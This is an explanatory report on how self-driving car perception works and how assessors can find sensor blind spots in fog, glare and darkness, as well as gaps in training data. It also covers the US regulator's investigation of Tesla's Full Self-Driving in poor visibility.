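# Finding Blind Spots, Training-Data Bias and Openings for Manipulation in Self-Driving Car Perception

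## How a self-driving car senses, decides and drives

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates using sensors and models trained on recorded driving. The car's perception system, which turns sensor signals into a description of the road, objects and people, can fail for three reasons. The first is a hardware limit. For example, a camera may gather too little light from a person in dark clothing on an unlit road, and further training cannot recover the missing light. The second is bias in the training data. A camera may record a wheelchair user clearly, but the model gives the shape a low score because the training data included too few wheelchairs. The third is deliberate manipulation, in which someone alters the scene or the sensor signal to make the car perceive or act wrongly. These causes overlap in practice, since someone trying to deceive a car benefits from targeting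 existing weaknesses in its sensors or training data. In all three cases, a bystander may see only a car that did not slow down, so telling the causes apart takes some knowledge of what happens between the sensor and the brakes.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. It is the sensor that lets the car read road signs and tell a red light from a green one. A single image doesn't record distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, position on the road, movement, or the overlap between two cameras' views. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, that many vehicles rely mainly on cameras because they are cheap, and that cameras perform poorly in low light.

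Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that bounces off something 40 metres away returns after roughly 267 billionths of a second. Pulses sent in many directions produce a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light. It captures shape and distance well but provides little information about colour.

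Radar sends out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing wave has reached a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Movement towards or away from the car also shifts the echo's frequency, which gives speed directly. Radar works better in rain and fog than cameras do, but its picture is coarse, so it may not distinguish a person standing beside a parked van from the van itself.

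Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses all of these sensors on one vehicle. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views out to 500 metres, plus microphones for sirens. According to Waymo (2026), the overlap lets short-range lidars add accurate distances to what the cameras record nearby, and lets lidar and radar take over where rain or dirt limits a camera's view. Tesla relies on cameras alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that better models cannot make up for missing sensing. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo. Still, it is hard to dispute that a model cannot detect a person if none of the car's sensors register them.

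### One pedestrian, from detection to braking

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The car covers almost 14 metres every second. Firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, would stop it in about 16 metres. That leaves about 1.7 seconds for the car to detect her, decide to stop and apply the brakes.

The first step is detection, in which a neural network processes the camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each around a possible object. Classification gives each box a label, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "car", and a confidence score. Many detectors do both in one pass. The label matters because later steps treat a pedestrian, who may turn or stop, differently from a lamp post.

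Tracking then links the boxes from successive images. If a person's box appears slightly further left a tenth of a second later, the software treats both boxes as the same person and estimates how fast she is walking left. A good tracker can keep following her when the detector misses her in an image or two. If the detector misses her repeatedly, the software loses her history and its estimate of where she is heading. Prediction uses the track to work out several likely paths for her over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path and speed for the car that keep clear of them.

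The plan is often a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times. The control stage turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in research systems built for a driving simulator. Simple feedback controllers convert the waypoints into commands, and some systems add rules that can overrule the learned model. In two of the systems, if the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, the car steers by the target instead. As far as the researchers know, none of the systems they attacked runs in a real car, but the lesson for an assessor still applies that a wrong output from the model does not necessarily make the vehicle move wrongly.

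There is less protection in the other direction. Khan and colleagues describe a standard chain in which each stage relies on the previous one being correct. If the earlier stages don't report a pedestrian, the planner can't plan around that person.

### What the confidence threshold trades

A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. The software treats boxes that score above a confidence threshold as real objects and discards the rest. In an invented example, a test route passes 100 pedestrians. With the threshold at 0.3, the detector reports 95 of them, along with 20 "pedestrians" that are really bins, posters and shadows. With the threshold at 0.7, it reports 80 of them and only 3 false ones. Raising the threshold, without changing the model, has increased the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, from 5% to 20%.

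Both settings carry risks. A car that misses a pedestrian can kill them, but a car that brakes hard for a poster may be hit from behind, and one that does so every few minutes is unusable. Developers can ease this tradeoff by requiring confirmation across several images, which takes time, or from a second sensor, which adds another way to miss something. A miss rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and both should be measured at the threshold the car uses on the road.

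### Combining the sensors, and adding a map

Sensor fusion combines camera, lidar and radar signals into one description of the scene. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects, for instance by projecting each lidar point onto the matching spot in the camera image. A few laser returns and a dim outline may then be enough for the network to detect an object, even if neither would be enough alone. Early fusion requires heavy computation and exact calibration. If a knock shifts a sensor by a small angle, the lidar points land on the wrong part of the image.

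Late fusion lets each sensor's software finish its own list of objects and then compares the lists. A common test projects the lidar's box into the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover; above a set value, the software treats them as the same object. What happens when only one sensor reports something is a design choice. Requiring agreement cuts false alarms and raises misses, and accepting any single report does the reverse, so this is the confidence threshold's trade over again at a higher level. (The comparison rule can itself become a target for attack.)

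Some cars also carry a high-definition map, a detailed record, made in advance, of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. To use the map, the car must know its own position, often to within centimetres. It estimates this from GPS and motion sensors, and by matching its surroundings to the map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's map as one more input, most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, that frees computing power for whatever is new. The map doesn't show pedestrians, and it can be out of date as soon as a road crew moves the lanes.

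### Where the car may drive, who must watch, and who can help

An operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is approved to drive itself. It can be small. In October 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas, mainly on low-speed routes that avoided highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). A weakness in snow matters much less if the car isn't allowed to drive in snow, as long as something reliably stops it when snow begins.

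The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, but the distinction that matters here is whether a human must watch the road. In driver assistance, which includes Level 2, the software may steer and brake, but a human must watch the road and take over when needed. In driverless operation at Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch while it stays inside its operating domain. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance. *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (Teslarati, 2026) reported that Elon Musk put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) gives a target of the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, and only in those that join Tesla's own fleet. Cars with Tesla's older Hardware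 3 computer will never get unsupervised driving.

When an attentive driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed, there is no crash and possibly no report. A supervised car can therefore have a clean record even if its software often misses pedestrians.

Driverless cars have remote assistance staff, who answer a car's questions or suggest a path. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff reply to requests from the driving system rather than monitoring vehicles continuously, and that the system may reject their replies. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way signal delay was 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility, a shuttle operator, lets its staff approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote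 to the US Senate that its design rules out remote driving and that a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026).

Remote staff sometimes do more than advise. Waymo's US-based event response team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told the Senate that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies, all of which declined to disclose how often staff step in. The report also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, even though the car can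 reject bad advice.

Remote assistance is of limited help with blind spots, the conditions or kinds of object that a system repeatedly fails to handle. The car requests help only when its software registers a difficulty, so a pedestrian missing from its object list doesn't trigger a request.

### Separate modules, end-to-end models and models that use language

The chain described above is a modular design. Separate programs handle detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and each passes a readable result to the next. An engineer can therefore check the record of a near-collision to see whether the pedestrian was on the list of objects. The drawback is that the list leaves out anything its designers did not think to include, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder before crossing.

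An end-to-end driving model is a single learned model that turns sensor input into a planned path or control command. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued for this approach in a post on 25 October 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Training adjusts the whole network at once, so it uses steering errors to correct even the layers that process camera images. Tesla's model takes input from several cameras, navigation maps and the car's own motion. Elluswamy thinks end-to-end training teaches judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to steer round a puddle or whether an animal by the road means to cross (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*).

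Waymo also replaced many small models with a few large ones, but not with a single model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower one, built with Google's Gemini, that processes camera images together with language. Both feed a component that predicts other road users' movements and proposes paths. Waymo trains the whole system together, as Tesla does, but the system also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. His evidence is Waymo's internal testing, and Tesla's case likewise rests on the company's own account.

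The chip maker NVIDIA makes the most use of language. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA model that takes in camera video and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, and then produces a path of 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds. The paper reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness, and uses them for hints about unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The two positions still overlap, because NVIDIA's model generates the path with a special decoder rather than in words. NVIDIA also hedges in its DRIVE AV software by running a safety-certified perception and planning system beside the end-to-end one.

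### What an outsider can inspect

Waymo's object lists would let an investigator tell whether a car failed to detect a person or detected them and misjudged their path. But Waymo keeps the models and logs, so outsiders depend on what the company or a regulator releases. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the kinds of intermediate output an investigator could ask for: objects, semantics, written rationales and predictions for other road users.

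Outsiders can observe only a Tesla's behaviour and its screen. Elluswamy says the company has built tools to make the network interpretable, but these are internal. According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 replaces the explicit model signals on the screen with a single generated visualization. A realistic picture of a pedestrian is weaker evidence than a marked detection, because nobody outside Tesla can check how closely the picture matches what controls the brakes.

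NVIDIA publishes the most. Anyone who accepts the terms can download Alpamayo's weights (the numbers set by training) and its code. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines 3,462 lines of that code and identifies the steps that slow the model down. Nobody outside Waymo or Tesla could do this kind of study on their cars. NVIDIA (2026) states that the published models are large "teachers" that run in data centres, that a car would carry a smaller "student" trained to copy one, and that the first production vehicles with such students should arrive around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A blind spot found in the teacher therefore still needs to be checked for in the student. The model's written explanation for a path is also not necessarily the actual cause of that path. Alpamayo's developers had to train the model to make the two agree,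 and they report a 37% improvement, which implies that the explanation and the action did not always match beforehand.

How opaque an end-to-end driving model is depends partly on how much effort its developers put into making it interpretable. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a model that beat leading systems on a simulator benchmark while keeping its decisions interpretable, though simulator results may not carry over to real streets.

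### How developers collect and label training data

Models learn from recorded drives. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet records the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, far more than anyone could use, so software selects the clips worth keeping. Waymo once relied on human driving but now has more driverless mileage than manual. An automated "critic" flags poor driving in the driverless trips, and engineers retrain the models on those cases. Both companies select data before training, so their models don't learn from events the selection misses.

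A label is the right answer attached to a training example. For a detector, a human annotator draws a box around each object in the image or point cloud and picks its class from a fixed list. If the annotator skips a half-hidden child, training treats that patch of the image as background. If the list has no entry for a mobility scooter, the annotator must assign it to another class or leave it out. An end-to-end model can be trained without boxes, using the path the human driver took as the label, so it also learns the driver's habits.

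Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a large model write labels for a smaller one. For *Alpamayo-R1*, humans labelled weather, lighting, signals, important objects and the reasons for a manoeuvre, while a separate vision-language model labelled driving behaviour in bulk. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that some explanations in earlier datasets named no action ("be cautious"), cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or relied on events later in the video, which the car could not have known about. In response, NVIDIA first identified the moment of decision and then allowed only evidence from before it.

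The amount of training data makes it hard to check. NVIDIA says it trained its newest model on about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million written explanations, all held privately. The public dataset has 1,700 hours from 25 countries, with lidar on nearly every clip and radar on just over half. Its training clips come with 1,728 human-verified explanations. When a model writes the labels, its misses enter the training set as correct answers, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal them.

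### Facts to obtain about a vehicle

- The exact software version and computer hardware, and whether a human must watch the road.
- The operating domain in writing, and what the car does when conditions leave it.
- Which sensors cover each direction, at what range, and what keeps them clean.
- How the system resolves a disagreement between sensors, and whether it depends on a detailed map.
- The miss rate and the false-alarm rate for pedestrians and cyclists, both at the threshold in use on the road.
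- Which intermediate results the car records, how long the company keeps them, and who may examine them.
- Where and when the developer collected the training data, who or what labelled them, and how many labels a person checked.
- What remote staff can do, how often they do it, and how the car behaves when nobody answers.

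## Finding the limits of the sensors in weather, light and darkness

An assessor can predict many of a vehicle's blind spots from its sensor list before any test drive. The assessor draws a plan of the car, divides its surroundings into front, sides and rear, and marks which sensors cover each part. Then, for one condition at a time, the assessor crosses out the sensors it weakens and checks what the remaining ones can still do. In fog, for example, a car with a camera and a radar facing forward but only cameras at the sides will probably have trouble detecting a cyclist coming up beside it.

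It is better to count kinds of sensor than units. Waymo's 13 cameras protect the car if a stone chips one lens, but fog weakens all 13 at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The sensors that are left must also be able to do the job in question. Lidar and radar, for example, are no help when the sun behind a traffic light washes out its colour. (A child hidden behind a parked van is a different problem, which depends on where the van is and not on the weather.)

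*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how cameras, lidar and radar fail, points out that two safety standards apply. ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the conditions. Weather mostly falls under the second, so a manufacturer can truthfully report no sensor faults in a car that can't detect pedestrians in fog.

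### Low sun and darkness

When the sun stands just above the road ahead, the brightest part of the camera image saturates, meaning its pixels reach their maximum value and record no detail. Light also scatters inside the lens and off any dirt on it, which washes out the rest of the picture. A shorter exposure brings back detail in the sky but turns a pedestrian in the shade almost black. A lidar's receiver picks up sunlight at the laser's wavelength, which makes weak returns from distant objects harder to detect. Radar is unaffected. Low sun is predictable, so an assessor can use a street's compass bearing and a table of sun positions to list the dates and times when the sun will sit at the end of the road, and test then.

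At night, a person 80 metres from the headlights receives about a quarter as much light as a person at 40 metres, and takes up a quarter as much of the image. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects. The camera can amplify the signal instead, but this also amplifies the noise. Elon Musk has acknowledged on X that small animals on dark roads are particularly difficult for Tesla's cameras, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. Lidar and radar don't need daylight, although dark, matt clothing reflects less of the lidar's laser light.

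### Fog and dust

A fog droplet is typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. That is larger than the wavelength of visible light or of a lidar's laser, so droplets scatter both strongly. Car radar works at 77 to 79 gigahertz, where the wavelength is nearly 4 millimetres, so it passes through fog with little loss.

Fog weakens a lidar's signal more than a camera's because a laser pulse crosses the fog twice, while light from a pedestrian crosses it once to reach a camera. One common definition of visibility is the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. If the visibility is V, the share of light left after a distance d is about e^(−3d/V). In thick fog with 50 metres of visibility, a camera receives about 30% of the direct light from a pedestrian 20 metres away, while a lidar receives about 9% of the return it would get in clear air. At 40 metres the shares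 are about 9% and 0.8%. A lidar can work with very weak returns, so these rough figures don't translate directly into lost range, but they show that lidar has no natural advantage over a camera in fog.

Fog close to a self-driving car also reflects its lidar pulses. Most units report only the two or three strongest reflections along each ray, so they can miss another car if its reflection is weaker than those from the fog in front of it. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They parked cars 10 to 20 metres from a prototype lidar, released patches of artificial fog in between, and recorded the full signal before the unit discarded anything. In their hardest condition, where the fog cut the reflections from the cars to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true surface produced one of the three strongest peaks in the signal on only 34.9%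 of rays. When they counted only the two strongest peaks, the share fell from 79.7% in the lightest fog to 25.5% in the hardest condition.

These figures are shares of laser rays, not miss rates. A detector may still recognise a car from a third of its points, but a pedestrian starts with far fewer. The loss is also greater at ordinary driving distances than at 20 metres.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) compared sensors in a driving simulator, using about 660 scenes, each in a clear version and at three densities of fog. Adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every density. However, the simulator applies its fog to the camera and lidar data, so radar's advantage is at least partly a result of how the simulator works. The paper also tested software that removes fog from images. Standard scores of image quality were poor predictors of whether this software helped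 the detector, so a clearer picture in a demonstration is weak evidence that the car detects more.

Dust affects light in much the same way as fog but can arrive far more quickly. A car may drive into a dust cloud from a ploughed field or a lorry's wheels within a second or two, which leaves little time to slow down.

### Rain, snow and dirty lenses

Heavy rain weakens radar signals more than fog does because raindrops are millimetres across, close to radar's wavelength. A film of water on the radar's cover weakens the signal further. Drops on the glass, spray from other vehicles and headlights reflected in the road degrade camera images. Lidar picks up false points from raindrops. It can also fail to detect the road, because a wet surface reflects the laser forwards like a mirror and sends little light back to the car. This also makes standing water hard to measure on flooded roads.

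Snowflakes produce false lidar points and hide the scene from cameras. Snow on the ground covers lane markings, and ploughed banks don't match the shapes stored in a map. Radar works well in falling snow until wet snow packs onto its cover. *K-Radar* contains 58 sequences from real drives, recorded partly in bad weather. *RAF* (2026), a study of sensor fusion, sorts them by the state of the camera image. Snow, rain or fog covers the whole image in 9 sequences, leaving no object visible, and covers part of it in another 28. These proportions don't show how often an ordinary car would meet such conditions.

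Dirt usually affects one sensor at a time, so overlapping views help more here than they do in fog. A patch of mud creates a small blind area that stays fixed relative to the car. Possenti and colleagues cite studies showing that water and dust on the cover degrade radar as well. (Someone can also blind a sensor on purpose, and the car may show the same symptoms.)

### How a car detects that its own sensing has degraded

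A degradation detector is software that checks whether a sensor is still good enough to drive by. For a camera, it can measure contrast, sharpness and the number of saturated pixels, or look for a patch that stays still while the rest of the scene moves. For lidar, it can count how many rays return from the road surface, where the pattern is normally steady, and how many return from the empty air just in front of the car. Some designs use a learned model that labels an image "fog" or "glare" with a confidence score.

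A stronger check compares a sensor with a source that the weather or light does not affect. If radar tracks a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong. A car with a detailed map can detect that its sensor range has dropped if it recognises a building only at 40 metres instead of the expected 100. But combining sensors does not by itself check them. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion can hide a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. The car then drives normally with one fewer working sensor than its designers assumed, and the problem appears only when a second sensor weakens.

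A car with only cameras has to detect degraded images from the images themselves. Thin fog can hide a car ahead and leave what looks like an empty grey road, with nothing in the image to reveal the problem. If the training data contained few examples of dust at sunset, both the object detector and the degradation detector may fail in those conditions. A degradation detector that warns at every shadow also annoys drivers, so developers have a reason to make it less sensitive, even though it will then miss more real degradation.

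A correct warning can still come too late if it starts only after the car has entered fog. At 100 kilometres an hour, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, plus the distance the car travels while the driver looks up and reacts. If visibility is 50 metres, which the car covers in 1.8 seconds, the warning may not prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle.

### The US investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

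The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this kind of failure since 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The inquiry covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

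NHTSA closed that preliminary stage on 18 March 2026 and raised the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the toll was still one death and one injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing paper, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

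NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opens the new stage under the same title. It estimates the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and adds six recent incidents for review. It also gives the history of the degradation detector, which Tesla developed when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

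Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a small number, but a crash rate can't be calculated without knowing how many miles those vehicles drove in fog or glare. The count is also probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count excludes near misses in which the driver braked in time.

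On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate, including the claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". The maximum fine for not answering is $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of about $139 million.

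NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. On the same day, it closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The inquiries concern the two errors that the confidence threshold trades off against each other, missed hazards and false braking.

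Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the detailed records of each crash. The analysis was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which was published after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played a part. NHTSA still refers to an "alleged defect". An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, as a Bloomberg report in TTNews explained in March, but it can also end without one.

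The questions in NHTSA's July letter are also useful for assessing other cars. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, the greatest distance at which it classifies one, and the accuracy of its speed measurements, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how much longer it then takes to warn the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

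### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Musk makes two arguments for using cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his explanation for switching radar off: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), meaning that radar added more confusion than information. This is plausible for older, coarse radar, which can mistake a bridge over the road for an obstacle. The software then has to choose whether to rely on the radar or the cameras, and if it wrongly chooses the radar, the car brakes hard for nothing. Musk also argues that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

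Tesla supports its case with crash figures. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with supervised FSD engaged, against Tesla's estimate of 699,000 for the US average. A fairer comparison is with manually driven Teslas using features such as automatic emergency braking, which go about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. FSD still goes roughly 2.4 to 2.7 times as far. But the figures describe software and an attentive driver together and don't separate foggy days from clear ones, so they can't show whether cameras are enough in fog. Tesla has also claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

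The comparison with human eyes is weaker in fog because people drive badly in it. Ikeda and colleagues cite an estimate that fog contributes to about 40,000 crashes a year in the United States. In reply to Musk, Jalopnik asks why a maker wouldn't use sensors that can "perceive the environment better than humans can". Waymo's Thirumalai takes the same side. The simulated results in *FogDrive* and the physics both support them on radar. But Jalopnik goes too far in claiming that poor visibility has little effect on lidar, since the measurements in *Fog-FWL* show large losses in dense fog.

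Musk may partly agree. In *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relayed a report by the car news site Electrek that he once wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed. According to the same second-hand account, Tesla engineers warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

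Cost is a real objection to adding sensors, and TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that laser systems like Waymo's are more expensive. Cars with more sensors also don't yet have a wide track record in bad weather. Ikeda and colleagues observe that commercial robotaxi services are concentrated in warm cities with clear weather. The evidence supports the conclusion that a car without radar has no good substitute for its cameras in fog or dust, and so needs to recognise those conditions early and stop driving in them. It doesn't show that camera-only cars crash more overall.

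### A worked example

A hypothetical driverless shuttle serves city streets day and night at up to 50 kilometres an hour. It has cameras on all sides, one roof lidar that covers every direction, and one forward-facing radar. Only the front camera has a washer.

The shuttle should never drive too fast to stop within the distance at which its remaining sensors still detect a pedestrian. Suppose it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. If it can detect a pedestrian at 20 metres, its top safe speed is about 39 kilometres an hour. At 10 metres, it is about 26. The entries below are predictions from the sensor list and should be replaced with distances measured in a track test.

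| Condition | Sensor lost or weakened | Sensor left | What the shuttle should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Front camera, including traffic-light colours; lidar at long range | Radar; lidar at short range | Slow down and prepare to stop at any signal it can't read. Route around the street at those times. |
| Unlit road at night | Cameras beyond the headlights | Lidar and radar | Continue at a speed set by how far away lidar detects a person in dark clothing. |
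| Thick fog | All cameras and the lidar | Radar, in front only | Avoid lane changes and turns across traffic. Pull over at the nearest safe place. |
| Heavy rain | Cameras; lidar returns from the road; radar slightly | All three, weakened | Slow to match the measured detection distance. Suspend service above a set rainfall. |
| Snow | Cameras, lidar and lane markings | Front radar, until snow covers it | Finish at the nearest safe stop and accept no new trips. |
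| Sudden dust cloud | Cameras and lidar, within seconds | Radar, in front only | Brake smoothly at once, switch on the hazard lights, and leave the lane if the side is known to be clear. |
| Mud on the front camera | One camera | Lidar, radar and neighbouring cameras | Wash the lens and check again. If the patch remains, stop safely and wait for staff, because the shuttle can't reliably read traffic lights. |
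| Mud on one side of the lidar | Lidar in that direction | One side camera | By day, slow down and return for cleaning. At night, stop safely, because that side now depends on a camera in the dark. |

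## Finding what the training data left out

A car can have a working sensor for every condition in its operating domain and still miss things that were rare or badly labelled in its training data. A data audit looks for these gaps by comparing the training data with what the car will meet on the road. The audit can't prove that a gap causes misses, but it shows where to test first.

### Counting the data against the road

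The auditor starts from the written operating domain and lists the road users, objects, road layouts, light, weather, seasons and places it includes. Collision reports, weather records and roadworks permits help because a list drawn from the driving data would have the same gaps as the data.

Next, the auditor should count how often each item and combination appears in the training data, including the number of separate people and events as well as labelled boxes. If the camera follows a cyclist for 20 seconds, with two labelled images a second, it adds 40 boxes of the same cyclist on the same street.

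Ten attributes with four values each produce 720 pairs of values, 7,680 triples and more than a million full combinations. No dataset covers them all, so the auditor counts pairs and triples, drops the impossible ones, and concentrates on those that are common on the road or dangerous. A combination, or cell, is thin if it has too few examples given how often the car will encounter it and how much it varies. A few hundred images may be enough for a standard stop sign but not for construction vehicles, which come in many shapes.

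Finally, the auditor compares miss rates in thin and well-filled cells on images held out of training, matched for distance and how much of the object is hidden. If the miss rate is no higher in the thin cell, the model has probably generalised from similar examples. A high miss rate in a well-filled cell suggests a sensor limit, bad labels or an object that is hard to recognise.

### A gap in a combination of three

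Suppose a developer has 100,000 training images. Of these, 30,000 were taken at night, 20,000 show rain and 10,000 include a cyclist. Each pair of conditions also seems well covered, with 4,000 images of rainy nights, 1,500 of cyclists at night and 900 of cyclists in rain. But only 12 images show a cyclist on a rainy night. If the three conditions were independent, about 600 would (100,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1). Perhaps the developer recorded most of its rainy nights on motorways, where cyclists are rare.

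| Cyclists in the data | Training images | Miss rate on fresh images |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 7,612 | 4% |
| Night, dry | 1,488 | 7% |
| Day, rain | 888 | 8% |
| Night, rain | 12 | 31% |

Twelve images are also too few for a test. A detector that found all 12 cyclists could still have a true miss rate of around 20%. The auditor therefore records 200 new passes by a varied group of riders on a closed track, and the detector misses 62. If the passes are independent, the true miss rate is probably between 25% and 37%. If darkness and rain each added only their own difficulty, the expected rate would be about 11%.

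The sensors might still be the cause, since headlights reflecting off a wet road could make rain and darkness together harder to see through than either alone. So the auditor repeats the test with pedestrians, who appear in many of the other rainy-night images, and the detector misses only 10% of them. That makes the training data the more likely cause. The auditor could get better evidence by adding images of cyclists on rainy nights to the training data and testing the new model on cyclists it has never seen.

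The overall miss rate for cyclists would not have revealed this gap. The 12 images are 0.12% of the cyclist images, so missing all of them would barely change that rate. In a city where people cycle home on wet winter evenings, such cyclists could make up a far larger share of those on the road.

### Rare road users

The public driving dataset nuScenes, collected in Boston and Singapore, has far more labels for adults on foot than for cyclists, motorcyclists or children. *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance* (Katare, Noguero and colleagues, 2025) reports 149,921 labels for adult pedestrians, 21.61% of the total. Bicycles have 17,060 labels and motorcycles 16,779, or about 2.4% each. People using personal mobility devices have only 2,281, and children 1,934.

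The researchers then trained several models. In normal conditions SqueezeNet, a small image model, scored 86.3% for pedestrians, 77.8% for motorcyclists and 54.7% for cyclists. At night its cyclist score fell to 7.5%. These scores are average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and when a smaller share of its detections are false.

Rarity can't explain the 23-point gap between cyclists and motorcyclists, because the two are almost equally common in the data. The study also varied the mix of classes during training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the original counts. Counting examples helps identify which classes to check, but some objects are harder to recognise than others. The models also confused cyclists with motorcyclists.

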